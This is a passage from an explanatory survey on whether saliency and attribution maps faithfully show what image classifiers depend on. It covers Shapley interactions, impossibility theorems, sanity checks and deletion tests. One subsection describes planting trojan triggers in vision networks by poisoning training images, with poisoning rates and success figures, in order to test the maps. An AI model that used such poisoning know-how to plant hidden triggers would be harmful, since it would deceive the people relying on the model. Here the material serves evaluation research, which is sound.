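The exact numbers depend partly on the choice of index. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes several other indices, which distribute the effects of larger combinations differently. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, would give 5/6 within a pair and −1/6 across pairs, but the groups here would be the same.

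Scores for pairs can fail in the same way as scores for single parts. Suppose any two of three parts are enough for the label, so that f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃. Any two parts have an interaction of 1 when the third is hidden and −1 when it is visible, which average to an index of 0 for every pair. Each part has a Shapley value of 1/3. A model that adds 1/3 to the score for each visible part would have the same values. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that, for one family of indices, scores for combinations of up to k parts are fully reliable only if the model has no interactions among more than k parts.

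### An impossibility theorem

The four-part example concerns how parts combine. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also fail on the simpler question of how the output would respond if a single feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline.
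- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get by itself.

The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For any way the output might respond to the feature in a neighbourhood of the input, the class must include models that respond that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Many ordinary neural networks can do this. The theorem also has a technical condition that the baseline must include values of the feature outside that neighbourhood.

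Suppose someone wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as an output that rises with a feature and one that falls. They see only the attribution scores, and may use any rule to decide between the two. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it recognises any model of one kind, and its specificity is the lowest probability for the other kind. The theorem states that

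specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both. So without further assumptions about the model, the scores can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. Linearity and completeness require that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline. We can keep a model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjust its values further away until the score is any number we like. We can therefore give the same score to two models that behave in opposite ways near the input.

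Suppose a patch has a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black. As the brightness increases from 0.7 to 0.9, one model's class score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while another's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both class scores are 0.5 at the patch's actual brightness and 0 when it is black. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore both assign the patch 0.5 in each model, although brightening it slightly would raise one class score and lower the other.

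Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly distinguish outputs that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not, if the changes are small enough. In the four-part model, the gradient correctly shows that a tiny change to any one part has almost no effect, but it gives no information about which parts belong together.

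Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead running the model on many altered inputs and observing how its output changes. Their formula for one feature gives a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ after n runs, where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the largest change in the feature, and L limits how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. For ten features together, they estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

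### Robust maps and useful changes

A second impossibility result concerns maps meant to show how to change a model's decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores always point towards a change that would improve the output enough, whenever such a change is within reach. A method is robust if small changes to the input never make its scores jump. They prove that for any reasonable measure of improvement, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties.

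Their simplest example is f(x) = x². Suppose a person can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise f by at least 0.5. Between −0.25 and 0.25, they can succeed by moving in either direction. Just to the left of this interval only moving left works, and just to the right only moving right works. The score must therefore be negative on the left and positive on the right. If it never jumps, it must be 0 somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though both would work.

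The same can happen with images when the output depends on how two regions compare. Fokkema and colleagues describe an automatic check that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. If the two are equally bright, making the background lighter or darker would help the picture pass, but the gradient is 0 everywhere. For one rejected picture, all the saliency maps they tested were flat.

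As one solution, they suggest reporting a set of possible changes instead of a single map, much as a list of sufficient sets avoids choosing between the two pairs in the four-part model. Their theorem is narrower than the one about complete and linear methods because the conflict arises around inputs where the best direction switches. But it also applies to methods that are not complete, including plain gradients.

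### How strong interactions are in practice

The theorems show that an attribution map can fail for some model. Defenders of these maps can reply that trained models might mostly add up evidence from separate parts of real images. If so, one score per part would be a good approximation for most photographs.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks and found little support for this reply. On three collections of small images, they used attribution methods to predict whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated gradients, SHAP and plain gradients all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the simpler local methods sometimes did much better. The image results are less informative about objects because a single pixel is much smaller than a beak or a wing.

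Enouen and Liu tested a ResNet-50 classifier on photographs of 200 bird species. It identified the species correctly 65.0 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for a version that could only add up evidence from separate patches. Allowing that version to use combinations of patches within two-by-two blocks raised its accuracy to 45.8 per cent, and three-by-three blocks raised it only to 46.8 per cent. The remaining gap suggests that the ordinary network uses combinations of distant patches or of many patches, although Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive design might narrow it. These figures are averages over a difficult task, so the network may still add up separate evidence in many individual photographs.

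Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary gradient maps with maps made by recalculating the gradient while gradually blurring the unimportant pixels. Across their eight photographs, the ordinary gradient was nearly sufficient for some and misleading for others. In a photograph of a hummingbird on a feeder, both maps selected the bird for the label "hummingbird". For "whistle", the network's second choice with a probability of 0.06 per cent, the ordinary map selected both the bird and the feeder, but the recalculated one selected only the feeder. The study doesn't isolate the effect of combinations of parts, because a network can also respond nonlinearly to a single part.

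Deng and colleagues measured interactions directly in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Pairs of patches interacted strongly when few or nearly all of the other patches were visible, but only weakly in between. They attribute this to the number of possible contexts, or sets of other visible patches. In a grid of 49 patches, a pair has only one context with no other patches visible but about 16 trillion with 23 others visible, and the larger number makes the training signal less stable. If the networks only added up evidence from patches, the interactions would be 0 in every context. The measurements show how interaction strength varies between contexts, but they don't give the share of a class score that comes from interactions.

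Interactions might still be few and simple enough to list. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which concerns language models, cites evidence that transformers' outputs depend mainly on a small number of combinations, each involving few inputs. This would make it practical to list the combinations, but a single map would still be inadequate, as it is even for the four-part model, which has only two sufficient pairs.

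Vision-language models provide a clearer case for scoring pairs. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, studied CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. They combined four photographs into one image, wrote texts that named one to four of the objects, and measured how well each method linked the words to the right patches. The result for Shapley values fell from 0.70 with one object to 0.37 with four, where random scores would give 0.25. Shapley interactions scored 0.83 with one object and 0.86 with four. The test favours interactions by design, since a single map can't link a patch to one word and not another. It also doesn't test whether two parts of an image work only together.

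### The cost of finding combinations

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Baniecki and colleagues give an example with 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text, which form 25,425 pairs. They can reduce this to 2,556 pairs by keeping only the 72 inputs with the strongest individual scores. Even so, they used about two million masked combinations of image and text for each explanation. Ordinary attribution maps for such models take about a second to compute.

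Selecting inputs by their individual scores can also miss parts that matter only together. In the four-part model, a filter based on gradients or single deletions would keep none of the parts. Integrated gradients are safer in this case because they give every part 1/4. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses them to select ten patches per image, after describing the full computation of interactions for image classifiers as "intolerable". Its experiments still took between four and eight hours.

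Finding one minimal sufficient set can take much less computation than calculating exact Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that exact Shapley values require every subset of the features, while the number of subsets to check for one minimal set grows only linearly with the number of features. Each check can still be difficult if the set must guarantee the label whatever the other features are. Finding one set is also not enough to recover the grouping when several different sets are sufficient.

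*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by using second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one pixel changes as another pixel changes. The method starts from an important pixel, adds the pixels that interact strongly with it, and repeats this to build larger sets. In the paper's tests on four families of image classifier, its maps were more faithful than those of earlier interaction methods.

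Second derivatives at the full image can still miss a combination that has a backup. In the original four-part model, the second derivative for the beak and feeder is 1 − x₃x₄, which is 0 when the wing and flower are present. For the beak and wing, it is −x₂x₄, which is −1 at the full image. The pattern of zeros and negative values reveals the grouping, but H-Sets, as defined, keeps only pairs above a threshold. With a positive threshold, it would find no sets here.

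H-Sets is also biased toward grouping pixels within the same segmented region. This helps produce coherent regions but makes the method less likely to group a beak with a separate feeder. Finally, it combines the scores of all its sets into one saliency map, which no longer shows which pixels belong to which set.

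## Does a map that falls on the object show that the model depends on it?

Even if a map can't show how parts work together, it might show whether the model depends on the object at all. People often argue that if the map for "hummingbird" falls on the hummingbird, the classifier must have used the bird to choose the label.

This argument has the unstated premise that the map is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a faithful map as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no other regions. If such a map falls on the bird, the model depends on the bird. But a localisation score can't show that a map is faithful, because it only compares the map with an outline that a person drew.

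Suppose a classifier chooses "hummingbird" entirely because of the red feeder. A map that follows sharp edges near the centre of the photograph might fall mostly on the bird and get a high localisation score, while a faithful map would fall on the feeder and get a low one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, so a model will learn to look for the cross. A person would judge a map that highlights the cross to be bad, although it correctly shows what the model relies on.

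### When localisation and faithfulness come apart

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. They trained some classifiers in the ordinary way and gave the others an extra objective, which rewarded a classifier if its Grad-CAM map moved with the image when the image was flipped or cropped.

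The extra objective brought the maps closer to the tumours. The map peaked inside the tumour in 36 per cent of images, up from 27 per cent, and 18 per cent of its total score fell inside the tumour, up from 11 per cent. But the maps did not clearly become more faithful. On three tests of faithfulness, which add or remove highlighted regions, the new training did better than ordinary training on one (0.78 against 0.73), worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and the same on the third (0.57).

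For pituitary tumours, both kinds of classifier were right more than 94 per cent of the time, but fewer than 13 per cent of their maps peaked inside the tumour. Earlier research had found that other cues in this collection, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice, are enough to predict the type of tumour. The classifiers may have used those cues, though Akter and colleagues didn't establish whether they did. If so, some of the maps that peaked outside the tumour accurately showed what the classifiers relied on.

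A map can score well without any information about the model, as the central blob does in the pointing game. *READ* (2026) reports a similar control for video classifiers, a fixed central map. The table compares it with four real methods on videos of people handling objects. The pointing score is the share of frames in which the map peaks inside a box around a hand or an object. The faithfulness score is higher if the class score rises quickly when the highlighted patches appear and falls quickly when they disappear.

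| Map | Pointing | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed central map | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| MambaLRP, a form of relevance propagation | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The same two methods lead on both localisation and faithfulness, so the two properties are somewhat related here. But the central map equals or beats two real methods at pointing and is much less faithful than either. The choice of localisation measure also matters, since READ puts a larger share of its positive score inside the boxes than MambaLRP (0.86 against 0.81) but is less faithful.

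### Replacing what the model has learned

Another way to check a map is to change the model and see whether the map changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this kind:

- In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer until nothing the network had learned was left. They also tried randomising one layer at a time.
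- In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

If a map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it can't be showing what the network has learned. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

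The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. If they ignored the signs of the scores, as many heatmaps do, the maps from before and after randomisation ranked the pixels similarly. With the signs included, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random.

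Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained model. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to that output, and the researchers used a one-layer network to explain why. Neighbouring units respond in the same way in a uniform part of the image, so the gradient is constant there, but at an edge the responses change and so does the gradient.

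Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that edges also attract people's attention. A map that emphasises edges therefore tends to look right to a person, whether or not it reflects the model.

### What the randomisation test assumes

The first test assumes that a good map should change a lot when the model's weights are randomized. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that maps should depend on the model, but their *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* gives several reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

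One reason is that random noise gets an excellent score, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. Plain gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain their good scores.

A faithful map may also have to stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave it out both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, some connections bypass the randomised layers, and the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones.

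Guided backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation test. But when Binder and colleagues replaced the highlighted regions with blurred copies, it did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, so its maps probably contain some useful information about what the output depends on.

The videos in *READ* show that passing the weight-randomisation test establishes little. When the researchers randomised the weights, the new maps from all four real methods had a correlation of 0.06 or less with the originals, so all four pass easily, including the two that were no better than the fixed central map at pointing.

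### One object in the middle of the picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task may have distorted the original results. Some of the 2018 tests used MNIST, whose images each contain a handwritten digit and nothing else. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and the digit is also the correct thing to highlight for a trained network, so their maps could look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. Yona and Greenfeld suggested that ImageNet photographs might have the same effect, since they tend to show one centred object.

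They restated the problem in causal terms. We want to know what effect the choice of model has on the map. But the task, meaning the images and the labels that go with them, influences both what the trained model learns and which image the tester uses. It is a common cause of the two, or a confounder, so the comparison has to take account of each task separately. For an image x, the effect is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

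where S(x; M) is the map for model M, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, M′ is an untrained model, and the last term is the probability of task t given the image. The 2018 test considers only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld argued that if the maps differ on some other task that could include the same image, the method does respond to the model.

They then designed tasks on which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. The trained network's guided backpropagation map for an intact digit now clearly differed from an untrained network's map.

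In another experiment, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One always came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that didn't affect it. They trained a network until it classified about 77 per cent of the pairs correctly. In their example, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for an untrained network and for one without the extra training. Plain gradients gave similar results.

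These examples are good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But they weaken the argument from localisation for ordinary photographs. If trained and untrained networks can produce much the same map whenever there is one centred object, a map that falls on the object isn't good evidence that the trained network depends on it. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both methods they studied pass the revised version.

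### Planted triggers

A more direct test is to give a model a known dependence and see whether the maps find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues did this with trojans, associations deliberately planted in a network. They pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images, relabelled those images, and continued training the network. A smiley emoji anywhere in an image then made the network choose "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time.

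The emoji's outline is known, so a map can be checked against it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on two networks with planted triggers and measured the correlation between each map and the trigger's outline. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

When the measure was instead the average difference between the map and the outline at each pixel, most of the methods now beat the edge detector most of the time. But all except one did worse than a blank map in almost every case. The exception was one of the oldest methods, the sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, which consistently beat the blank map. This may be because it gives scores close to zero to parts of the image that don't affect the output.

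A map can have a higher average error than a blank map and still be informative. The trigger was 64 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel image, so it covered about 8 per cent of the image, and a blank map has an average error of 0.08. A map that gave every pixel of the trigger 0.5 and every other pixel 0.1 would have an average error of 0.13, even though it highlighted the trigger five times as strongly as everything else and a person could easily find the trigger. However, a map could beat the blank one just by marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else.

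Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so their triggers should be easy to find. Poor results are therefore more informative than good ones would have been, because a method that finds an emoji might still miss a weaker dependence on a feeder.

A map that outlines only the trigger can also be incomplete. A green star made the network output "orangutan" only if it appeared on a picture of a wallet. Casper and colleagues ensured this by adding the star to pictures of other things without changing their labels. The output depends on the star and the wallet together, so a test that counted only the star as correct would penalise a map for highlighting the wallet.

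### Newer tests with known answers

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, also used planted triggers but scored the maps differently. Each image has two versions, one with the trigger and one without. Their test replaces the highlighted pixels in the triggered version with the corresponding pixels from the trigger-free version, then checks the model's prediction. The replaced pixels therefore show ordinary image content instead of grey squares.

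Yang and colleagues consider object outlines to be only partial information about the correct map. Even in one earlier benchmark, where the objects were computer-generated, they cast shadows, so a model could use information about an object from pixels outside its outline.

Domeniconi and colleagues avoided this by pasting filled and empty flat circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six kinds of shape had the same range of backgrounds, so the networks couldn't use the background to identify the shape. They trained four networks to about 99 per cent accuracy, applied ten attribution methods, and measured how similar each map was to the shape.

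This design gives good reason to treat scores on the background as mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a network uses the whole shape or only part of it. A network might recognise a filled square from a quarter of it, such as one corner and a little of the inside. A map that highlighted only that quarter might be perfectly faithful, but its similarity to the full shape would be just 0.5 out of 1.

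Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes mainly to test which common scores for maps are trustworthy. Average Drop, a widely used score, measures how much of the class score is lost when the image is multiplied by the map. It had the weakest correlation with the known answers. In a separate check on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well on this score as maps from real methods. Multiplying a photograph by such a map only halves its brightness, and a classifier can often still recognise it.

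There is limited evidence that newer attribution methods do better on such tests. Domeniconi and colleagues report that their method, RefineCAM, consistently outperforms existing methods. It uses maps from deep layers to clean up more detailed maps from earlier ones. But they also designed the evaluation, and its main score combines faithfulness with how compact and stable a map is. The score agreed well with the known answers for the artificial shapes, so the result deserves some weight, but it doesn't show that RefineCAM would find what a model depends on in an ordinary photograph.

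### What people learn from the maps

Even an imperfect map could be useful if it helped people understand a model. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested this with 42 people who had some experience of machine learning. The participants did two tasks:

- They chose which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. One model had learned to detect buses and trains. The other had learned from mislabelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead.
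- They predicted whether a model would change its answer if part of the image was blurred.

Some participants saw no maps, and the rest saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps. The researchers drew the oracle maps using simple rules, not a model, to make the answers as clear as possible, so these maps give a rough upper limit on how much maps could help. Participants saw the maps either with the practice examples only or with the test questions as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

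| Maps shown | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the maps made a statistically significant difference. The result closest to significance was that people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout did worse at choosing a model. But each group had about six people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

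Im and colleagues also report that maps helped people describe the models more accurately, but only the oracle maps did so, and only in the first task. In that task, 41.7 per cent of people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without maps and 12.5 per cent of those with real ones. In the blurring task, the maps seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. Blurring didn't change the model's answer when it had found no bus or train in the original image. Of the people without maps, 83.3 per cent noticed this, compared with 33.3 per cent of those with oracle maps and 12.5 per cent of those with real ones.

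Leavitt and Morcos summarise two earlier studies with similarly modest results. In one, maps didn't improve people's predictions of how a model would answer questions about images, and in the other they helped only slightly.

One possible reason is that people judge a map by how well it covers an object. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 90 people looked at Grad-CAM maps beside a photograph with one object outlined. They saw nine versions of each map, with different display settings, and selected those that captured the object. On average, they selected 3.6 versions if the map covered too much and 2.4 if it covered too little. Their answers also varied widely between maps with similar overlap scores.

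People may therefore accept a map more readily when it highlights both the hummingbird and the feeder than when it highlights only the beak. If the model used only the beak, they would tend to prefer the less faithful map.

### What a localisation score is evidence for

A localisation score directly measures how well a map finds objects. To find out what a model depends on, we also need to know how often the map would fall on the object when the model doesn't depend on it.

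Suppose we think a classifier is equally likely to depend on the bird or on the feeder. If it depends on the bird, the map peaks there 90 per cent of the time. If it depends on the feeder, the map still peaks on the bird 80 per cent of the time, because the method favours edges and the centre of the image. A peak on the bird then raises the probability that the classifier depends on the bird only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the map peaked on the bird only 10 per cent of the time when the classifier depended on the feeder, the same peak would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

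A localisation score on ordinary photographs can't show how often a map falls on the object when the model is using something else, because nobody knows which photographs those are. Scoring a central blob and an edge detector the same way gives a rough idea of how well a map could do without any information about the model. Planted triggers and paired photographs are better because the researchers decide what the model should depend on, but the rate they give may not apply to a different model or to natural images.

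## What removing an object from an image can establish

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on an object in a photograph is to remove the object and run the model again. But every pixel must have some colour, so removing a bird, for example, means replacing it with something else. The test therefore compares the bird with a particular replacement, and a different replacement may give a different result.

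### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal can also test a whole attribution map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two most popular tests of this kind, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*. They wanted tests that didn't rely on human outlines, because a faithful map can score poorly against an outline.

The deletion test has three steps:

- Rank the pixels by their scores on the map.
- Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour such as grey, a few at a time, and run the classifier after each step.
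- Plot the class score against the share of pixels replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.

A small area under the curve is good because it means the class score fell quickly. Suppose we replace a fifth of the pixels at each step. With one map, the score goes from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0. With another, it goes from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0. If we join the points with straight lines, the areas are 0.18 and 0.50, so the first map does better on this test.

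The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Here a large area is good.

Deletion mainly tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. These criteria can favour different maps. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a bird a score of 0.90. The wing alone scores 0.60, and hiding it leaves 0.85. The beak alone scores only 0.10, but hiding it leaves 0.62. A map that highlights the wing therefore does better on sufficiency, while one that highlights the beak does better on necessity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between three common criteria. They argue that neither result has to be a measurement error, because the general idea of faithfulness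 does not specify what an explanation claims about the model. Whoever picks a criterion has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation.

Tests with the same name can differ. Trędowicz and colleagues remove the least relevant pixels first and stop at 90 per cent, so in their deletion test a larger area under the curve is better. *FRInGe* (2026) uses blurred pixels for both deletion and insertion, although Petsiuk and colleagues had decided against blur for deletion because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contains. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), the replacement, how it is applied and the step size together determine which altered images the classifier receives. A high insertion score therefore shows only that the highlighted pixels are sufficient for that series of images.

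### Models that hardly react to masking

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) describes another popular score, Faithfulness Correlation. The tester replaces a random set of pixels with a baseline, records the model's output, and repeats this with other random sets. The score is the correlation between how much replacing each set changes the output and how much attribution the map gives that set.

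In the HiLRP study, Nishankar and colleagues calculated this score for 118 combinations of a model and an attribution method. The averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while the scores for individual images had a typical standard deviation of 0.23. Methods that located objects well scored no better than those that located them badly. The researchers attribute these results to modern models' robustness to masking, since hiding an important region barely changes the output and so leaves almost no variation for a map's scores to correlate with.

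Comparing averages with the spread across individual images somewhat overstates the noise. If each average covers 100 images, as in the study's main benchmark, chance would typically move it by only about 0.02, so a few of the differences may be real, but they are too small to justify choosing one method over another.

### Grey, blur and missing patches

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, replacing the deleted pixels with 11 different baselines, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline.

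Which pixel matters more can depend on how the pixels are altered, even if the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Turning A black lowers the score by 0.2, and turning B black lowers it by 0.9, so B matters more. But adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score on average by 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that for models of this kind, integrated gradients is among the best methods with a black baseline, while the plain gradient is among the best with noise.

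Insertion gave more stable rankings because about 80 per cent of its score came from images very unlike the training images, as measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. This stability is not reassuring, since the score depends largely on how a classifier handles such unfamiliar images.

A crude replacement can also add evidence for another label. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied how blacked-out pixels bias a model's predictions. In one of its examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a photograph of a flatworm with random squares masked gets the label "crossword puzzle", which the pattern of squares slightly resembles. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly warned that restoring an oval region on a plain background might produce the label "balloon". In such cases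 the original label may disappear because of the mask's shape, even if the prediction didn't depend on the hidden content.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner form of removal, since a programmer can leave out the hidden patches altogether. The breast MRI study in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared a version of this with painted patches. The researchers trained a transformer on 792 scans to distinguish malignant lesions, benign lesions and healthy breasts, and used 116 other scans to test seven saliency and attention methods. They hid patches in four ways:

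- "black", a value darker than anything in the test scans
- "white", a value brighter than anything in them
- the lowest brightness in the scan itself
- attention masking, which blocks the patches from the transformer's attention computation.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random ranking of patches and for three of the methods. A smaller area is better. Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout weighted by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

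| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

A random ranking did about as well as the real methods with black patches, probably because black patches disrupt the model wherever they are. The real methods did much better than chance with attention masking. The order of the two best methods also varied with the replacement, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that either is better under a particular replacement.

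Some of the methods' advantage came from being given the class to explain. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. The study covers one task and one model, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly.

Attention masking shows what a model does without information about a region. We have to replace the lesion in the image with healthy tissue to learn what the model would do if there had been no lesion. Choosing between these counterfactuals resembles choosing the relevant alternatives in Goldman's account of knowledge.

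### Generated backgrounds

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed filling the removed region with plausible content. Let r be the region, xᵣ its content, x₋ᵣ the rest of the image, and c the label. They defined the class score without the region as

p(c | x₋ᵣ) = E[p(c | x₋ᵣ, xᵣ)]

where E is the average over everything that might plausibly appear in the region, given its surroundings. An image-generating network supplies samples of this content.

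FIDO also searches for the region. It gives each pixel a probability of being replaced and adjusts these probabilities to find a small region that keeps the class score high when the network fills in everything else. The researchers also searched for a small region whose replacement lowers the score, but this produced more artefacts. They suspected that this search was too easy because changing the image towards any of the 999 other labels can lower the score.

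Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling in removed parts of an image, using 1,971 photographs. Maps made with the strongest generator had the smallest share outside the box around the object, but this measures only localisation. In a removal test on 1,533 photographs, using these maps also lowered the class score with the fewest replaced pixels. That test filled the gaps with the same generator, which may have favoured these maps.

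*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses a newer generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint a map's highest-scoring patches as the classifier's second choice of label. The map does well if the classifier switches to that label. With grey, blur or average colours in those patches instead, random maps often did about as well as real ones, whereas repainting separated them clearly. But repainting doesn't test the effect of an object's absence, because it puts something else in the object's place. If the generator turns a hummingbird into a bee-eater, the label may change because of the bee-eater's features rather than the hummingbird's absence.

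In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector trained to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They replaced the whole seals it found with generated ice or water, and in 36 of 44 photographs the detector then found no seals at all. They also pasted the original seals from each photograph onto 15 new backgrounds, including deserts and offices, and the detector missed them in only 42 of 660 images. Together, these results are good evidence that the detector depends on something about the seals and needs little from their surroundings.

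The researchers concluded that the detector relies specifically on the seals' shape. Removing a seal also removes its colour, texture and size, so removal alone can't establish that the detector relies on shape. When they tried to replace seals with boats, 20 of the boats looked plausible, and the detector still labelled half of those as seals. It may therefore respond to some feature that seals and boats share. In some photographs, removing one seal made the detector more confident about its neighbour, so the score for one animal can depend on another.

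Filling the removed area with a generated background works badly when a model relies on the background. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow around it. A faithful map would highlight the snow, but a generator would replace it with more snow. The classifier's score would stay high, so the faithful map would fail the deletion test. Picard and colleagues propose using an artificial image that produces no activity just before the classifier's final layer. In their tests, it offered a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training images. But each model needs its own artificial image, and that image doesn't show the scene without the dog.

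### Removing objects from 307 scenes

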